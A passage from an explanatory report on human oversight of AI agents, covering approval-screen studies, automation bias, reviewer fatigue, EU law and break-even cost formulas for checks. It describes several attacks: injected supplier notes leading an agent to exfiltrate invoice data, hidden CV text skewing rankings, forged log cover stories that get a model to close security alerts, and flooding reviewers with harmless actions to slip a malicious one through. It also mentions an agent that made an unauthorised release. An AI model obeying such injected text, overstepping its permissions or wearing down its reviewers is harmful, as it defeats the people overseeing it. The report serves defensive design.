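In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved nearly half of them. In the third group, participants could set each rule to allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

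Participants may have welcomed some of the overreaching actions. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The 34 blocked about 68% of the other overreaching actions.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless at the moment of approval. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Injected instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to object.

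The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
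| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The fourth screen quotes the user's restriction and shows, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer has to conclude that the restriction forbids sending it. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from arranging them was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens.

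The volunteers also received accurate statements. In real use, software would have to work out the consequence first, and the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who relies on such statements could be more easily misled when one is missing.

Both studies found much higher refusal rates than Anthropic did, possibly in part because their participants saw bad requests more often. Half of all requests were bad in one study and 7 in 18 in the other, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session. The studies also differed in participants, tasks and wording, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of frequency. A reviewer of refunds or code changes at an ordinary company probably sees bad requests even less often than Anthropic's testers did.

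### When the model's verdict comes first

The person at a checkpoint often sees a score or recommendation before looking at the evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have found it in settings from aviation to medical diagnosis, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

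*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that closely resembles verdict manipulation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

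Other experiments have found less bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, paid online participants did tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. Anthropic's paid testers resemble the online participants, which is another reason to think its 13.6% figure may be too low for developers protecting their own systems. The radiologists, however, were experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

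Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people with agents under an attacker's influence. The nine scenarios included managing email and choosing a job candidate with an agent's help. The researchers presented the scenarios as ordinary work to keep participants from looking for attacks. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

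In the earlier example of hidden text in CVs, a recruiter who reviews the model's shortlist before inviting anyone is a human checkpoint. But the recruiter sees the manipulated ranking, probably does not see the hidden text, and may never open the CVs of candidates who were pushed down.

A model that reviews another model's verdict can have the same problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a model judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence directly. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims also removed some helpful corrections.

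### Independent evidence and fewer requests

A reviewer can judge a case before seeing the model's verdict. This also lets a company measure how far the verdict changes people's minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, collected estimates with and without AI, and with and without time pressure. It measured the AI's influence as

w = |F − B| / (|F − A| + |F − B|)

where B is the person's independent estimate, A is the AI's and F is the person's estimate after seeing it. The value is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. If a reviewer first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 35%, then w is 15/20, or 0.75. Applied to fraud scores, this means that an attacker who moves the displayed score by 0.15 would move the reviewer's own by about 0.11. Someone who has not seen the displayed score cannot be pulled towards it, though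 the attacker's text may still mislead them directly.

Evidence from outside the model's account also helps. For example, a reviewer of refund claims could see the order record and the customer's earlier claims as well as the fraud score. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, models that summarised other models' reports stopped repeating false conclusions once they also received the source. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues benefited similarly when the screen showed more of the record.

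More detail can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of how people check the recorded steps of a browser agent. In the first, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a pizza order, although the cart held only two. The researchers later built a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they felt more confident in answers whose errors they missed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and the process can look just as reasonable when an attacker has given the agent false information.

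Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to check. Some of the warnings they tested increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because displaying warnings made the system seem protective of the user.

People may concentrate better when they are asked about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can protect less well because the reviewer gets tired and approves everything. Its results come from a model of fatigue, not from human participants, but they are consistent with Anthropic's figures. Suppose reviewers who see every action refuse 5% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did after 50 prompts. A filter that passes on only a few actions, including 90% of the dangerous ones, might keep reviewers at the 17% that the testers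 achieved early on. The checkpoint would then stop about 15% of dangerous actions (0.90 × 0.17), three times as many as without the filter. Software that blocked everything the filter flagged would stop 90%. For actions that are seldom legitimate, refusing automatically is therefore much safer than asking a reviewer, provided that the user has another way to get the work done.

### When a score is legally a decision

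Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that result solely from automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The law makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the individual has explicitly consented to, or that other legislation authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the individual can demand that a person intervene.

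On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The ruling largely prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 by having one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplied the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to refusal. The court reasoned that if only the bank's act counted as the decision, people would lack legal protection against the score that determined it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual does not invoke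 it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes.

The same reasoning could apply to a supplier of CV scores that nearly always determine who gets an interview, even if a recruiter sends the invitations. It is less likely to apply to a bot that labels GitHub issues, because a label rarely has a significant effect on anyone's life.

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone is creditworthy.

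These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for such uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028.

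Neither law sets a minimum share of bad outputs that a reviewer must catch. A company can measure the share its reviewers do catch by planting harmless test cases among the real ones, much as Anthropic did. If the reviewers refused only 5% of the test cases, the company would struggle to argue that their oversight was effective.

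## What automation gains and what checks cost

Companies let software act on a model's judgment mainly because human review is slow and expensive. Several have published figures for the savings, which are fairly easy to measure. The losses that review would have prevented are harder to measure, because successful manipulation is rare and often goes unnoticed.

### Measured gains

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the telecommunications company Ericsson and predates the use of language models for this work. Since April 2019, a classifier there has sent bug reports directly to a development team whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, which happens for about 30% of reports. Borg, Jonsson and colleagues (2022), in *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice*, found that the classifier chose the right team about 75% of the time, roughly as often as the engineers who assign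 reports by hand. Ericsson resolved the automatically assigned reports about 21% faster.

Assigning a report manually takes three senior engineers about two minutes, or 0.1 hours of work in total. One interviewee estimated that a report sent to the wrong team wastes 5 to 10 hours. At those figures, the classifier would save no engineering time if it were wrong just one or two percentage points more often than the engineers. The larger gain may be avoiding the wait for a meeting. In about half of the automatic assignments, the next meeting to assign reports was more than eight hours away.

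In *TianoForge* (2026), a language model triaged 37 firmware bugs in about seven minutes, against a historical average of 10.86 days. Waiting probably explains most of that difference too. The test used old reports, so nobody acted on the results.

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read carefully. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that learns from analysts' past decisions. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Sophos still sent analysts a sample of the alerts the system would have closed, and estimated from this that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. In all but two cases, the same incident raised another alert that the system handled correctly. The sample makes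 this estimate more credible than most, but the estimate covers only ordinary errors and doesn't measure how well the system resists an attacker.

A model can also save time when a person still makes the decision. At Adobe, agents diagnosed alerts from the company's online shop in 2.3 minutes on average, compared with 18.4 minutes for engineers and 33.2 for support analysts on similar earlier alerts. Bharadwaj and Tu (2026), in *Agentic Observability*, report that the agents found the faulty component in 88.4% of cases and the engineers in 82.4%. Adobe kept human oversight of high-risk repairs. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that security teams resolved incidents about 30% faster after adopting Microsoft's AI assistant, which helps analysts but leaves decisions to them. A company that credits all of its savings to unreviewed action therefore overestimates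 how much it would lose by adding human review.

Klarna, which offers instalment payments, reduced its customer service cost per transaction from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025. In its earnings report, the company said that customer satisfaction had remained steady, according to CX Dive. The same month, its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025).

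A randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba gives some support to both statements. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 support workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, and the others answered every chat themselves. The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was eligible to handle. The supervising workers paid more attention to their remaining chats, and average quality across all chats did not change much. Fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for the agent, so a company that automated most of its support might not get the same result.

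Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Customers chose whether to adopt it, and those with more work to automate may have been more likely to. A count of pull requests also does not show how many were useful. At two of the companies Anthropic describes, engineers review the finished pull request, so auto mode removed the checks along the way but not the final one.

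### When waiting does harm

Review can be harmful when an attack is already under way. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's computer systems and compared two ways to contain attacks.

| | Automatic containment | Human review of every alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
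| Reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks. Assuming that every attack does the same damage per minute and that the medians equal the averages, total damage is lower with automatic containment only if something else stops the 15 missed attacks within about 51 minutes. Speed matters most for attacks that do their damage early, such as malware that spreads quickly or a fraudulent transfer that leaves the bank within seconds.

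Two of the 16 automatic actions per day in the simulation hit legitimate activity. An attacker could try to cause such errors deliberately, as researchers did when they made antivirus software delete a database. A company can reduce this risk by automating only temporary steps, such as isolating a machine or holding a payment, and leaving deletion or permanent refusal to a person. Holding a payment still does some harm to an honest customer whose rent arrives late as a result.

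Companies usually find out whether a case was fraud, which isn't true of many other judgments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* recommends that in such cases a company measure both the model and the reviewers against the eventual outcome and use whichever predicts better. The comparison would have to include manipulated cases.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that an action results from successful manipulation, L the loss it would cause, q the share of manipulated actions that a check catches, and c the cost of checking one action. Without the check, the expected loss per action is pL. With it, the company pays c and still expects to lose p(1 − q)L. The check therefore pays for itself when

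c < p × q × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that one action in 100,000 is manipulated and each manipulated action costs $100,000. The expected loss is then $1 per action. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

| Check | Share caught | Value per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 13.6% | 14 cents |
| A classifier | 89% | 89 cents |
| A person in addition to the classifier | 0.6% more | About half a cent |

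If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, 14 cents pays for about eight seconds of review and half a cent for a third of a second. No one can review a command properly that quickly. But if one action in 1,000 were manipulated, review would be worth $13.60 per action, enough for almost 14 minutes. A person who spent that long on each request would probably catch more than 13.6%, so the company should not assume that q stays fixed as c rises.

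The rule treats each action separately, which implies reviewing either all actions of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one of them and β the strength of this spreading, the cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

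When h is below c, total cost is lowest if the share of actions left unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), capped at 1. In the book's illustrations, a company should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the review cost, and nearly all of them when the harm is 0.8 of the review cost. These figures assume that review catches every error. With the catch rates in the table, less review would be worthwhile.

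**False alarms.** A check also costs money when it stops a legitimate action. If it stops a share f of legitimate actions and each mistake costs k, the cost of the check rises by f × k. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% for its classifier in March. At that rate and $5 per mistake, false alarms add 2 cents. At 8.5%, the rate for the classifier's first stage alone, and $20 per mistake, they add $1.70, and even the 89% check loses money.

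At the lower rate, the check would still stop about 450 legitimate actions for every manipulated one it caught. This is tolerable in Claude Code because, as Anthropic explains, a false alarm usually only makes the agent try another approach. If a person had to review every stopped action, they would have to spot the real attack among hundreds of legitimate ones.

A one-in-100-million chance of losing $100 million also has an expected cost of $1, but the company cannot learn that probability from experience. If the true chance were ten times higher, the 89% check would be worth $8.90, but a company that took a million actions a year would still have about a 61% chance of going five years without an incident. If the loss would also bankrupt the company, paying more than the expected value is reasonable, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

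Both p and q change when an attacker can retry. In Canale's simulation, an automated attacker wrote cover stories into log fields, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool, to make a model close security alerts. Against a small Gemini model, the attacker succeeded in 22% of cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Fixed rules on which alerts the model could close reduced the eight-attempt rate to 30%. Against the stronger Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate.

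A check is more useful if catching one attempt prevents the next, for instance because the company suspends the account. Auto mode limits retries by returning control to the user after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session. Defenders can also improve a check after attacks get past it. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared attacks that had evaded the classifier, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%.

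Attackers can also target the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. The paper assumes how quickly a reviewer tires, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

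### Automating by default or requiring approval

One argument for automating by default is that users approve nearly every request, miss most dangerous ones and switch off checks that annoy them, so requiring approval everywhere adds a lot of work but little safety. Containment does not depend on anyone's attention. If a spending cap reduced the loss in the example from $100,000 to $1,000, the expected loss would fall to one cent per action, and no human review could be worth its cost. Permission limits make a system somewhat less useful, as the tests of least privilege showed, but a company pays most of the design cost only once.

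The case for requiring approval is strongest when a permitted action can itself cause the harm, as with a software release, a large transfer or the deletion of the only copy of a file. Containment then has no unneeded permissions left to remove. Such actions are usually few. Reviewing ten a day at ten minutes each takes less than two hours, which is worthwhile if one mistake could cost millions. A reviewer who sees only important requests, with evidence from outside the model, may do much better than Anthropic's testers did. Containment can also fail through a path that nobody mapped, as it did at Cline.

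Both sides would automate actions that are easy to reverse. Auto mode skips its check on edits inside the user's project because version control can undo them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and reserve human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. It would also slow or pause agents when reviewers are overloaded. Anthropic likewise advises human review for high-stakes production changes.

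Reviewers can disagree about actions that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labelled the same 125 agent actions in each role. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might disagree less, but a policy of "approval for consequential actions" gives little guidance until someone lists which actions count as consequential.

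*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. This is sensible for accidental errors, but to cover manipulation, an agent's track record should also include tests with planted attacks, preferably run by testers who can revise the attacks.

### Who bears the loss

The break-even rule gives the right answer for a company only if the company bears the whole loss. If it bears a share s, it will pay for a check only when

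c < p × q × s × L

If the company bears only 10% of the losses, the classifier that prevents 89 cents of loss per action is worth about 9 cents to it. If the check costs 20 cents, the company saves money by leaving it out, but other people lose more than the company saves. Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A company worth $20 million that risks a $100 million loss can lose only $20 million, and its customers and creditors bear the rest.

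This conflict can arise even inside one organisation. At Ericsson, Borg and colleagues found that automatic assignment saved time for the engineers who assign reports, while some development teams received more misrouted reports. One team asked to have automatic assignment switched off for its reports. An interviewee complained that there was no human to contact about a misrouted report, and said, "You just cannot fight a machine." These teams could at least complain to the colleagues who ran the system, and Ericsson let teams set their own confidence thresholds.

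Outsiders have less influence. Cline's maintainers saved time on triage, but the unauthorised release installed software on their users' machines. An employer saves recruiters' time by automating CV screening, while an honest applicant may lose an interview to someone who hid text in a CV. Outsiders also benefit from faster replies and lower prices, but the losses often fall on different people.

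Liability, refunds and contracts can raise the company's share of the loss and give it a reason to pay for better checks. They work best when the injured person can identify the harm, as with a stolen payment. An applicant who lost an interview because someone manipulated the ranking will probably never find out, and so won't bring a claim.
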